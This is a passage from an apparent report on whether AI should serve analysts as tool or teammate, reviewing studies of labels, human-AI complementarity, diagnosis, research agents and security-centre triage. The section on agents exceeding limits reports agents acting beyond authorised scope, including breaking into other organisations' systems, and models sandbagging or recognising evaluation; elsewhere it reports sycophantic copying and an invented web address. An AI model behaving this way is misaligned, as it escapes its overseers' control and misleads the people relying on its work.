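In the second study, 485 students imagined either a person or an AI joining their team as a "teammate" or a "support". The label made no difference to a person's perceived agency. For an AI, perceived agency averaged 4.68 out of 7 with "teammate" and 4.35 with "support", a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062).

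The third study tested the labels "tool" and "teammate" for an AI on 505 students. "Teammate" raised both perceived agency and perceived experience. The increase in perceived agency slightly raised three ratings, by 0.09 to 0.13 points: how useful the AI seemed, how easy it seemed to interact with, and how much students intended to interact with it. Once the analysis accounted for perceived agency and experience, the label lowered the same ratings by 0.27 to 0.42 points. The researchers suggest that the word may also make people feel threatened or worry about their jobs, but they did not measure this.

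They recommend intermediate labels such as "support" for today's systems. That advice goes a little beyond their evidence, since neither experiment compared "support" directly with "tool". The students in both experiments also only imagined the AI and never had to correct its work. People's reactions may also depend on what sort of mind they think the AI has. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that describing an AI as sentient changed reactions more, on average, than describing it as autonomous.

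For oversight, whether people find an AI's mistakes matters more than whether they accept the AI. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports an experiment in which managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. All three groups of managers received the same documents, but one group read that an AI tool had drafted them, another that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and the third that a human employee called Alex had.

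Across all 813 managers in the analysis, describing the AI as a tool or as an employee made no detectable difference to any of the main outcomes. The effect appeared only among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational charts (23% of managers in a larger initial survey said theirs did). Among these managers, review accuracy was 0.44 with the AI tool and about 0.07, or 16%, lower with the AI employee. The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of flagged items that really were errors. With the AI employee, these managers also asked for an extra review more often, by 22 percentage points, and held themselves less responsible for the documents.

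In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the result with a comparison. Someone who makes a mistake with a spreadsheet blames herself, but if she calls the spreadsheet Steve, she may start to think Steve made it. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, one manager told the researchers that this already happens in their organisation, where people ask why an AI agent called Kevin made a mistake.

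The finding is a useful warning, but it needs confirmation. If the subgroup's share of the experiment was the same as its share of the survey, it contained about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each description. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The finance managers' instructions said they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more carefully. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not check his work less well.

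Popular accounts make the result look more general than it is. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) is a summary from BCG, the consulting firm whose research institute took part in the experiment. It reports an 18% drop in errors found but doesn't mention that, in the draft, the decline appeared only in the subgroup. The subgroup may still be the better guide for an intelligence agency that puts "AI co-workers" in all its analytic software, because its analysts will see the label every day.

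### When an agent exceeds its limits

Delegation assumes that the AI keeps to its limits while the person is away. In 2026, several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents show that written instructions are not enough to prevent an agent doing analysis from opening a forbidden source, though they don't indicate how often that would happen.

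Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they warn that a system can still exploit loopholes in the goal it is given. If the port draft has to cite a source for every claim, the AI might cite reports that mention the right ship but don't support the claim. Trial runs may not reveal this behaviour, because some models in controlled experiments have recognised that they were being evaluated or deliberately performed below their ability.

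Limits can also get lost when one agent delegates to another. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. Suppose the analyst's AI asks a second agent to find every document about the soldiers' leases, but doesn't pass on the rule against contacting partner agencies. The second agent may send a request to one of those agencies because nothing in its instructions forbids it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them.

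A safer approach is to enforce the limits outside the AI. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that tie each agent to a responsible human owner and give it specific permissions for a fixed time. The owner can revoke the permissions early if the agent misbehaves. If the partner agency's database checked these credentials properly, the port AI couldn't open it without permission. The system could also alert the analyst when the AI requested a source outside its limits, so she wouldn't have to watch it all week.

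Credentials control which sources the AI can open, but not what it concludes from them. If the AI misreads a lease it has permission to open, the analyst will find the mistake only by checking that lease herself.

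## Whether people and AI together do better than either alone

Joint work on the port question takes a week of the analyst's time, while checking a draft the AI wrote alone might take an afternoon. If that draft would have been just as accurate, the extra days add no accuracy. The case for a teammate therefore depends partly on complementarity, in which a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. Complementarity also matters to defenders of tools, because they want a person to make the judgement even when the software is good.

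### Three scores

To find out whether a person and an AI are complementary, researchers need three scores on the same questions: the person's, the AI's and the pair's. Suppose an agency collects 100 past port cases in which it later learned the truth. Its analysts get 60 right by themselves, the AI gets 80, and analysts using the AI get 72. Using the AI raised the analysts' accuracy by 12 percentage points, but the agency would have got 8 more cases right by accepting the AI's answers without review. Anyone who saw only the analysts' scores, with and without the AI, would miss this and conclude that the partnership was a success.

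The analysts lose those points when they decide whether to overrule the AI. Suppose that, working alone, they would have correctly answered 15 of the 20 cases the AI got wrong, and that both would have missed the other 5. If the analysts always knew whose answer to accept, the pair would score 95. In practice they correct 7 of the AI's errors but replace 15 of its right answers with wrong ones, so the pair scores 80 + 7 − 15 = 72. The analysts and the AI made different mistakes and could have corrected each other's, but the analysts often couldn't tell whose answer was right. If they discussed the cases with the AI instead of choosing between two answers, they might do better, because together they could also solve some of the 5 cases that both got wrong.

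*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that clinics need to know whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, rather than how well the AI performs alone, since regulators require human oversight anyway. This comparison is sensible if the law already requires an analyst to sign the port judgement. The agency would learn from it whether to give her the AI, but not whether her involvement makes the judgement more accurate.

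### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published in journals and conferences between January 2020 and June 2023. Because they used different measures, the paper compared them using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much individual scores vary.

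On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small loss. They scored 0.64 above people working alone, a medium to large gain. The port example follows the same pattern.

The results depended on the type of task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination lost 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it gained 0.19, but the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks. The evidence that the two types differ is stronger than the evidence that creation tasks gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work includes a lot of routine writing or drawing that AI does well, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the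 person then made the final choice. The port question involves both types of task, because the analyst has to write an explanation and also choose one.

Relative skill mattered even more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. One experiment that used the same design for several tasks shows both results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues propose, but did not directly test, that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

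Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference. This gives little support to the hope that a tool will be safer if it explains itself, or that a teammate will be better if it communicates more. But in over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI beforehand, too few to show whether that works better. The meta-analysis also excluded any task that a person or an AI could not do alone. It is good evidence about AI as an adviser, from before the current language models, but weak evidence about a person and an AI reasoning together for a week.

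*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues. The meta-analysis found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians and AI working together did better than either alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

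People can also lose the benefit of AI help by trusting it too little. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This requires an AI whose confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. A hospital can check that on thousands of X-rays, but an intelligence agency has few judgements about ports to check it on.

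### A diagnostic partner

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a customised version of GPT-4 designed to do more than advise doctors. It diagnosed a case itself, compared its diagnosis with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised both and invited discussion. Seventy US physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Twenty-seven could consult the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered with their usual resources, such as medical databases, then saw the AI's opinion and kept or revised their answers. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who had written them.

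Physicians who used the AI first averaged 85%. Those who answered on their own before using it averaged 75% without the AI and 82% with it, and the 75% is the trial's figure for physicians without AI. Some of that improvement may have come from a second look at the case. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract, based on 30 responses. Neither group differed significantly from the AI, so the trial shows that the AI helped physicians but not that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

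The order made no significant difference to the overall score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. In the AI-second group, these scores rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI was copying the physicians. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but when it went second, those answers were already in its input. They examined 58 cases and counted how often the AI's list contained all three diagnoses that physicians reached without AI. It did in 48% of the cases where it had seen a physician's answers and in 3% of those where it had not.

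Once the port analyst has told the AI that she suspects an exercise, its agreement is weak evidence that she is right, because of this kind of sycophancy. She could first ask for its explanation in a separate session, then start the discussion and share her own.

The trial had no group that used AI as a tool, although its title suggests that a teammate beat a tool. The comparison is with an earlier study that used the same cases and found no significant benefit from an ordinary chat model. In that study, 32% of physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this trial, and the greater experience could explain part of the improvement. A third of the physicians in the AI-second group entered only the required text and never discussed the case with the AI, so for them it worked much like a tool that gives second opinions.

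### Product ideas and advertisements

*The Cybernetic Teammate* tested AI on work that people normally do in pairs. In 2024, 791 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble took part in a one-day online workshop. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without a GPT-4 assistant. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants thought of five ideas for a real problem in their business unit, chose one and developed it. Experts rated the results without knowing how each participant had worked.

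Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and adding a second person when AI was available barely raised the average score. About 15% of the solutions from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, the highest share of any group, compared with 6% for people working alone without AI. The lead of pairs with AI over individuals with AI on this measure was suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

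Participants with AI produced better ideas on average but picked their best idea less often. They did so about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that the AI's encouragement made people less critical, or that people understood ideas less well when AI had helped produce them. Participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose, so the result doesn't show how well an AI would choose.

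At Procter & Gamble, the better ideas more than made up for the worse choices. That trade-off would be less attractive in the port case. A company can make money from its second-best idea, but if the soldiers are a new garrison, all the analyst's other explanations are wrong, however plausible.

The experiment also had no AI-only group, so it cannot show that people and AI together do better than AI alone. For many participants, more than three-quarters of the final text came almost word for word from the AI. They may have guided the AI closely to get that text, but an AI working alone might have scored as well as they did.

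In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave the AI more initiative. They randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to decide whether to act. It could send messages, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI until afterwards, though almost everyone with an AI partner guessed correctly.

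In Ju and Aral's study, people with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads per person in 40 minutes than people with a human partner. Part of that difference comes from counting ads per person. If two people make eight ads together, each is credited with four, so one person who makes six with an AI counts as 50% more productive even though the human pair made more ads. Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone, so they could not tell how much the AI added to a person's output. They also had no AI-only group.

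On a seven-point scale, raters scored the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, they found no overall difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or time spent reading the report. People with an AI partner personally made 73% fewer text edits and sent more messages, many of them instructions. Much of this teamwork was therefore delegation, even though the software allowed equal participation.

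The human-AI ads also resembled one another more, and people who left more of the writing to the AI produced more typical ads. If the same happens in analysis, an agency that gives five analysts the same model will get less variety in their explanations. It should then give their agreement about the port less weight than agreement among five analysts who worked independently.

### Six days of research without a person

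All of these experiments fit within a working day, but sustained analysis takes longer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents nearly a week to work alone on questions from two papers that were not public, so the agents could not look up the findings. Human researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles a model's training data.

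The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 for using the model, plus computing power for experiments. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault by themselves. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again with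 a new approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An AI with the same habits, working alone on the port question, might drop the garrison explanation after reading five housing reports, then spend the rest of the week adding qualifications to a draft about an exercise. An analyst working with it might send it back to the housing reports. But Kirgis and colleagues had no group in which a person advised the agent, so their study can't show how much the analyst would help.

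The team acknowledges other weaknesses in the evaluation. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work, had their own preferred answers and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. To check whether the model or its software was to blame for the results, the team repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's software. It found more realistic data but again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. The grades were low enough that mild grader bias is unlikely to explain them.

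### How closely these tasks resemble analysis

| Study | Task and time | Person alone? | AI alone? | Together? | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnosis, about 10 minutes a case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Physicians using a scoring guide |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Product idea, one day | Yes | No | Yes | Business and technology experts |
| Ju and Aral | Advertisements, 40 minutes | No | No | Yes | Raters and users of X |
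| Kirgis and colleagues | Research paper, six days | No | Yes | No | Authors of the original papers |

Diagnosis is the most similar to the port question, since a physician also compares explanations of incomplete evidence. But the written cases included the patient's history, examination and test results, so the physicians did not have to decide what to look for, which takes up much of the port analyst's week. They also read the same case descriptions as the AI, so they had no private knowledge of the patient to add.

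The research task is closer in length, and its early choices affected all the later work. Its graders judged whether the work was good enough to publish, much as an agency's reviewers judge a draft, but a draft can satisfy reviewers and still be wrong. No one tried to deceive the participants in any of the four studies, whereas at the port, the other government may announce an exercise to hide preparations for an attack.

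Expert analysts also get much less feedback than physicians. The truth about the port may emerge years later or never, and an analyst who gave an exercise a 70% chance can learn little from one outcome about whether that forecast was sound. Analysts therefore have fewer chances to learn when to trust the AI. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that a good combination depends on knowing this, analysts could do worse with AI than these experiments suggest, even if they are just as expert.

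### Whether stronger models leave less for the person to add

In the meta-analysis, combinations did badly where the AI was better than the people, which is a reason to expect people to add less as AI improves. In the port example, analysts changed the AI's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right 22 times. Suppose a new model gets 95 of the 100 cases right and the analysts change its answers just as often. At most 5 of those changes can be corrections, so at least 17 do harm, and the analysts and AI together score no more than 83. That is better than their old score of 72 but well below the AI's 95. To avoid the loss, the analysts would have to notice that the new model is better and overrule it much less.

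On short written cases with all the evidence supplied, people may already be unable to improve on AI working alone. Physicians did not improve on a version of GPT-4, and models have become much stronger since. On longer work, agents in mid-2026 could carry out research but could not tell when to abandon an approach. In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, an agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. If analysis follows this pattern, AI will take over compiling the timeline of ship arrivals well before it can be trusted to decide that the exercise explanation has failed.

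The result for research may soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. They could not fairly test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do AI research.

Even a stronger model can't take account of the navy's warning to shipping unless someone gives it the warning. But the analyst could add the warning to the folder and then delegate the question. Her private knowledge is a good reason to involve her at the start, and again when something new arrives. It justifies a week of joint reasoning only if she can't tell in advance which parts of her knowledge will matter.

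### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies compares a tool with a teammate while keeping the model the same. A better experiment would use one model and one group of analysts in five arrangements:

- the analyst works alone;
- the AI works alone;
- the analyst uses the AI as a tool, for bounded requests only;
- the two work on the question jointly;
- the analyst delegates the question and reviews the draft.

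Each analyst would work in all four arrangements that involve her, in random order, and answer a different question in each. The reports and the deadline would be the same each time. The researchers would record her answers and her hours. They could also plant errors in the AI's work to measure the miss rate, the share of the AI's errors that she fails to catch.

The questions need known answers that neither the analysts nor the model have seen. Researchers can use real events from after the model's training, provided that the analysts did not follow them in the news. Fictional cases are easier to keep secret, but they favor whoever thinks most like the author. The analysts should give probabilities, which the researchers can score with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of an exercise scores 0.09 if there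 was one and 0.49 if there wasn't, so an overconfident pair would be penalized even if it was often right.

Such an experiment would take a lot of analysts' time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 72% and 80% correct, researchers would need about 440 answers in each arrangement if they scored each answer only as right or wrong. At a week per question, the joint arrangement alone would take more than eight years of one analyst's work. Researchers could reduce the number of answers needed by comparing the same analyst's results across arrangements and by scoring probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers. Shorter questions would also save time, but if they were too short, the experiment would no longer test sustained analysis.

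If joint work beat both delegation and the AI alone, supporters of AI teammates would have the evidence they now lack. If joint work only matched the tool arrangement, the analyst could send the AI bounded requests and put the pieces together herself, despite the argument that the port question does not divide neatly into parts. If the AI alone did as well as any of the other arrangements, the agency would need a reason other than accuracy to spend a week of her time.

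## How analysts and AI divide the work in practice

In most of the experiments above, researchers decided how people would work with the AI, but on the job analysts can decide much of this themselves. Records of their work can show whether they use AI as a tool, delegate to it or reason with it as a teammate. The most detailed records so far come from security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computer networks for intrusions.

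### An AI companion in a university security centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the security operations centre of a large university. Two doctoral students trained there and worked regular shifts as junior analysts, alongside 10 to 20 other students at a time, two full-time analysts and two managers. Their main job was triage. Detection software raises an alert, the alert becomes a ticket, and an analyst decides whether the activity is an intrusion or harmless, then closes the ticket with a written report.

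Most alerts are harmless, but an analyst needs a series of lookups to confirm it. Suppose an alert says that a campus computer contacted a suspicious address. The analyst checks the address's reputation with outside services and searches the network logs for the computer's internal address. A second system links that internal address to a device, and a third links the device to its owner. The doctoral students found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another and only a small part of the time judging alerts.

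The team built an AI agent, the Companion, to do the lookups and draft the report. An analyst gives it a ticket number. It retrieves the ticket and runs lookups one at a time, using each result to choose the next, until it has enough to write up the case. It runs on fairly small language models inside the university, so no sensitive data leaves the network. All its tools are read-only. It can search a log but cannot block an address, disable an account or close a ticket, so a run that goes wrong wastes some time but does not change the centre's systems.

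Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's system prompt, the standing instructions for which checks the model makes, when it abandons a line of enquiry and how it lays out the report. Some analysts check every outside address before they look at the internal logs. Others identify the device first and stop if they find an ordinary explanation, such as a software update. Each analyst could keep several prompts and switch between them.

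For the last four months of the fieldwork, the team offered the Companion to experienced analysts, who could choose whether to use it. The study covers 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026. Six analysts contributed, but three supplied 100 of the tickets. Two researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. They coded 78 tickets independently and agreed on 99% of their decisions.

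### Content, verdict and recommendation

Analysts used the Companion's text, whole or in part, in 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%). They agreed with its verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) in 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%). They usually either kept nearly all of the text or rewrote much of the report, and seldom edited sentence by sentence. Their most common edit was to paste in the whole investigation and remove the recommended action.

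The 69% figure overstates how much analysts favored the recommendations, because a benign draft recommends no action and so gives the analyst nothing to reject. At most 70 drafts proposed an action, and analysts removed it from 34 of them, almost half. They never added an action or strengthened one.

The study's counts also show how analysts treated each kind of verdict:

| AI's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst's verdict was milder | Analyst's verdict was more serious | Analyst struck the action |
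|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – | 10 |

When the two disagreed, the analyst's verdict was nearly always less severe than the AI's. In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the AI's stated uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. Fifteen of the uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign concerned the same kind of alert, which fires when a computer uses a Cloudflare tunnel. These tunnels let someone reach a machine on a private network from outside, and some attackers use them. But students at this university run their own devices, and the analysts knew it wasn't unusual for a student to set up a tunnel, while the Companion had no system it could query to find this out.

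The port analyst might delete a doubt for the same reason. The AI could flag the cancelled ferry service as unexplained, while she knows from ten years of watching the port that the army hires ferries every spring. Deleting the flag spares the minister a distraction if she is right, but if this spring is different, he reads a confident judgement with no sign that the AI's draft contained more doubt. The agency could avoid this by keeping the AI's original verdict on file with hers.

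In seven tickets, the AI's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Banstola and colleagues count one as a clear AI error. The alert had linked to a page about a known piece of malware as background, and the Companion reported that malware as if it had been found on the machine. They regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, which the analysts took as a reason to close the ticket.

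The 38 benign drafts deserve more attention than these disputes because analysts accepted the verdict in every one. They may well have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But dismissing a real intrusion is the most serious mistake in triage, and nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the study can't show whether an analyst and the Companion ever missed an intrusion together. The 67% figure also doesn't measure the AI's accuracy, because the analysts could see its verdict when they chose their own.

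In one ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any lookup. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues see such catches as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant and did not trust the AI blindly. But the study can't rule out automation bias, because it counts only the errors analysts noticed and not the ones they missed.

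### Screenshots, prompts and time saved

Analysts hardly used the Companion at first. It reported its lookup results as text, which they would not accept even when it was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating the lookups by hand, which cancelled the benefit. The analysts' own reports had always included screenshots from the services they consulted. In late May, the team made the Companion capture a screenshot of the page behind each lookup.

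This made checking much quicker. The Companion's model produced only text, so it could have made up a claim about an address's reputation but not a screenshot. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the tickets that followed. Over the 15 weeks the team tracked, the share of tickets that went through the Companion rose from about 1% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four.

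Only three of the 108 tickets date from before the change, which the team acknowledges is too few to compare how much text analysts reused before and after it. Use might also have grown because analysts became familiar with the system. The best evidence for the screenshots is what the analysts did and said at the time, and the doctoral students who recorded it had built the system.

Analysts also reused more of the AI's draft when they had written the prompt themselves. The median similarity between the draft and the final report was 98% for the 55 tickets that ran on an analyst's own prompt, and 70% for the 38 that ran on the original default. Even a report written from scratch scores around 50%, because it names the same machines and addresses. An analyst who tells the AI how she likes her reports has less to rewrite, so the higher score doesn't mean that the investigation was better.

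The figures on time are rougher. One frequent user closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes with the Companion, having estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another took 7.6 minutes, against an estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, well over the 8 minutes estimated for a routine ticket but within the estimate for a complex one. Based on these figures and the analysts' later comments, Banstola and colleagues estimate the time saved at 30% to 50%.

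The measured times include interruptions, so the analysts may have worked faster than the medians suggest. But nobody timed them doing comparable tickets by hand. They also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and if they picked the easier ones, the comparison makes the Companion look better than it is. All the analysts had at least six months' experience, so the results may not apply to beginners. The trial took place at a single university, and the Companion kept changing while it ran.

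### Why its builders say it is not "yet another tool"

By a "tool", Banstola and colleagues mean a rigid commercial product that makes analysts arrange their work around it. They contrast this with a system that fits the centre's existing routine and that its users can alter, though Shneiderman would want a good tool to have both properties. The paper's title, which seems to put the Companion among the teammates, is a fair description of how the Companion came to suit the centre, but it is little evidence of whether the AI shared in the analysts' reasoning.

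On most tickets, the analyst delegated the work by handing over a whole case, with the goal and limits already in the prompt, and then judging the draft. In 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent no further message after the opening request. The researchers had expected analysts to correct the Companion in conversation and were surprised by how rarely they did. In the other 17 tickets, analysts most often asked for raw evidence or a different format. Analysts also reran 14 tickets from the start, usually with a different prompt, much as a manager might return work with new instructions.

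The Companion looks more like a teammate over the whole four months than on any one ticket. Analysts gradually changed how it worked, and one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." But most of the adaptation came from people rewriting the prompts and researchers adding features. The AI retained no understanding of what each analyst knew or wanted. For example, it didn't learn that tunnels are ordinary on this campus unless someone put that in a prompt.

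The analysts' habits fit the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated. The analysts left most of the information gathering to the AI and made the decision themselves. The Companion can still shape the verdict through the evidence it gathers, much as the port filter does, so this arrangement is less safe than it looks.

A ten-minute ticket also leaves little room for an analyst and an AI to solve a problem together. Security triage follows a familiar procedure and has only a few possible verdicts, whereas the port analyst has to work out the possible explanations. The university analysts may have delegated because the work suited delegation, and they might behave differently with a week-long question.

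### Analysts with a chat model

An earlier study, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), found something closer to ordinary tool use. It analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered for a pilot and could use the model for any work task. Three researchers coded each query by its wording, subject and the task behind it, and grouped successive queries on the same topic into conversations.

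About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands. An analyst would paste a command from an alert and ask what it did. Another 22% asked the model to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and context and preferred to make the decision themselves. They recommend that investigation software show evidence by default and leave out the verdict.

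Most exchanges were short. About 41% of interactions were single questions. The rest formed 532 conversations, three-quarters of which had two or three queries. A few were much longer, including one with 37 queries over 12 days, but long gaps suggest that analysts were returning to old conversations after interruptions. Some of the longer ones were about CVs or performance reviews. Use also varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, and 34 were in the low-use group.

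The small number of requests for a verdict is weaker evidence of analysts' preferences than it seems. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could judge only what they pasted in, so they had good reason not to ask whether an alert was a real attack. An analyst may also not need a formal verdict if the model explains, for example, that a command logs in without a password and calls this suspicious. Singh and colleagues did not systematically code the model's answers, so they can't tell how often this happened.

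| | Chat model at eSentire | Companion at the university |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the AI could reach | What the analyst pasted in | Tickets, network logs, outside services |
| Usual request | Explain a command or improve a text | Investigate a ticket |
| Verdict | Analysts asked for one in about 4% of queries | AI drafted one for every ticket; analysts agreed with 67% |
| Typical length | One to three queries | One request, then a finished draft |
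| Closest to | Tool | Delegation |

The software accounts for much of the difference. At eSentire, GPT-4 responded to questions, so analysts used it by asking them. The Companion investigated tickets and included a verdict in every draft, whether or not the analyst wanted one. An agency that gives its analysts a drafting system should therefore expect more delegation, even if the analysts say they prefer to reach their own conclusions.

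Neither study shows that the AI improved security decisions. Singh and colleagues did not measure speed or accuracy, and some analysts may have used the model simply because it was new. But novelty is unlikely to explain the whole increase in use, from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024, because most of the later queries came from returning users.

### What analysts say they want

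Interviews give a more cautious picture than usage records. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports a study of 25 people who work in security operations. Most valued language models for repetitive tasks such as reporting and summarising threat information, but a majority rejected them for core security decisions, including detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Over-reliance was a central concern.

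The university analysts let an AI do much of what that majority rejected, since the Companion analysed each incident before they did. Their system showed its evidence, and the alerts they judged were routine. People may also object to "AI analysis" in general but accept a particular draft when they can see where each fact came from. So an agency can't learn how analysts will divide the work just by asking them beforehand.

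Interviews are more useful for finding out what analysts need from a system. Interviews with ten intelligence analysts guided the design of SmartBook, a 2023 system that drafts situation reports from news articles. SmartBook groups its claims under strategic questions and links them to sources. The links serve much the same purpose as the Companion's screenshots. But SmartBook also generates the questions, which gives it more influence over how an analyst frames a situation.

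Researchers have also studied the division of work before a suitable AI existed. In 2023, Emily Kuang and colleagues simulated an AI assistant, with a person supplying its answers, for people who evaluate software from recordings of its users. The evaluators asked, among other things, what the user in a recording had done and was thinking. A simulated assistant can show what people would ask of a competent partner, but not how they would divide the work with a real AI that makes its own kinds of mistakes.

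*Beyond One User and One Model* (Wang and Kuang, 2026), a later paper by the same group, reports that AI suggestions triggered confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, when they came before evaluators had done their own analysis. Suggestions that came after the evaluators' analysis served as a useful check and increased trust. The Companion always went first. At the port, the analyst could write down her own explanation on Monday morning before opening the AI's.

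Wang and Kuang propose letting teams set different limits on the AI at each stage of an analysis. A senior analyst might keep it out of the first reading, so that junior colleagues learn the material, and use it later to organise their findings. They also note that several people usually share an analysis, while most AI systems serve one user at a time. In a team, whoever controls the AI may dominate the discussion. The studies behind these proposals concern evaluations of software, and *Beyond One User and One Model* is a position paper, so intelligence agencies would have to test the proposals.

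### Summaries with and without a person

Kramer and colleagues (2025) studied how language models could help write incident summaries, using 18 analysts and 50 real security incidents. Banstola and colleagues report that in this study, summaries written by the AI alone often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. When analysts and the AI wrote the summaries together, analysts could spend less effort, and the text was more readable and consistent.

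This supports keeping a person in the work, at least with the models of that time, but it is weaker support for treating the AI as a teammate. A person can improve an AI's summary by correcting it or telling it what to include, without the two exchanging hypotheses. A summary also describes an incident that people have already investigated, while the port analyst doesn't yet know what has happened.

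Companies have made stronger claims about speed. Google (2024) said that generative AI let its staff write better incident summaries 51% faster. That figure covers only the writing. If writing the summary takes a tenth of an investigation, halving that time shortens the investigation by 5%.

### Five weeks with an agent that speaks up

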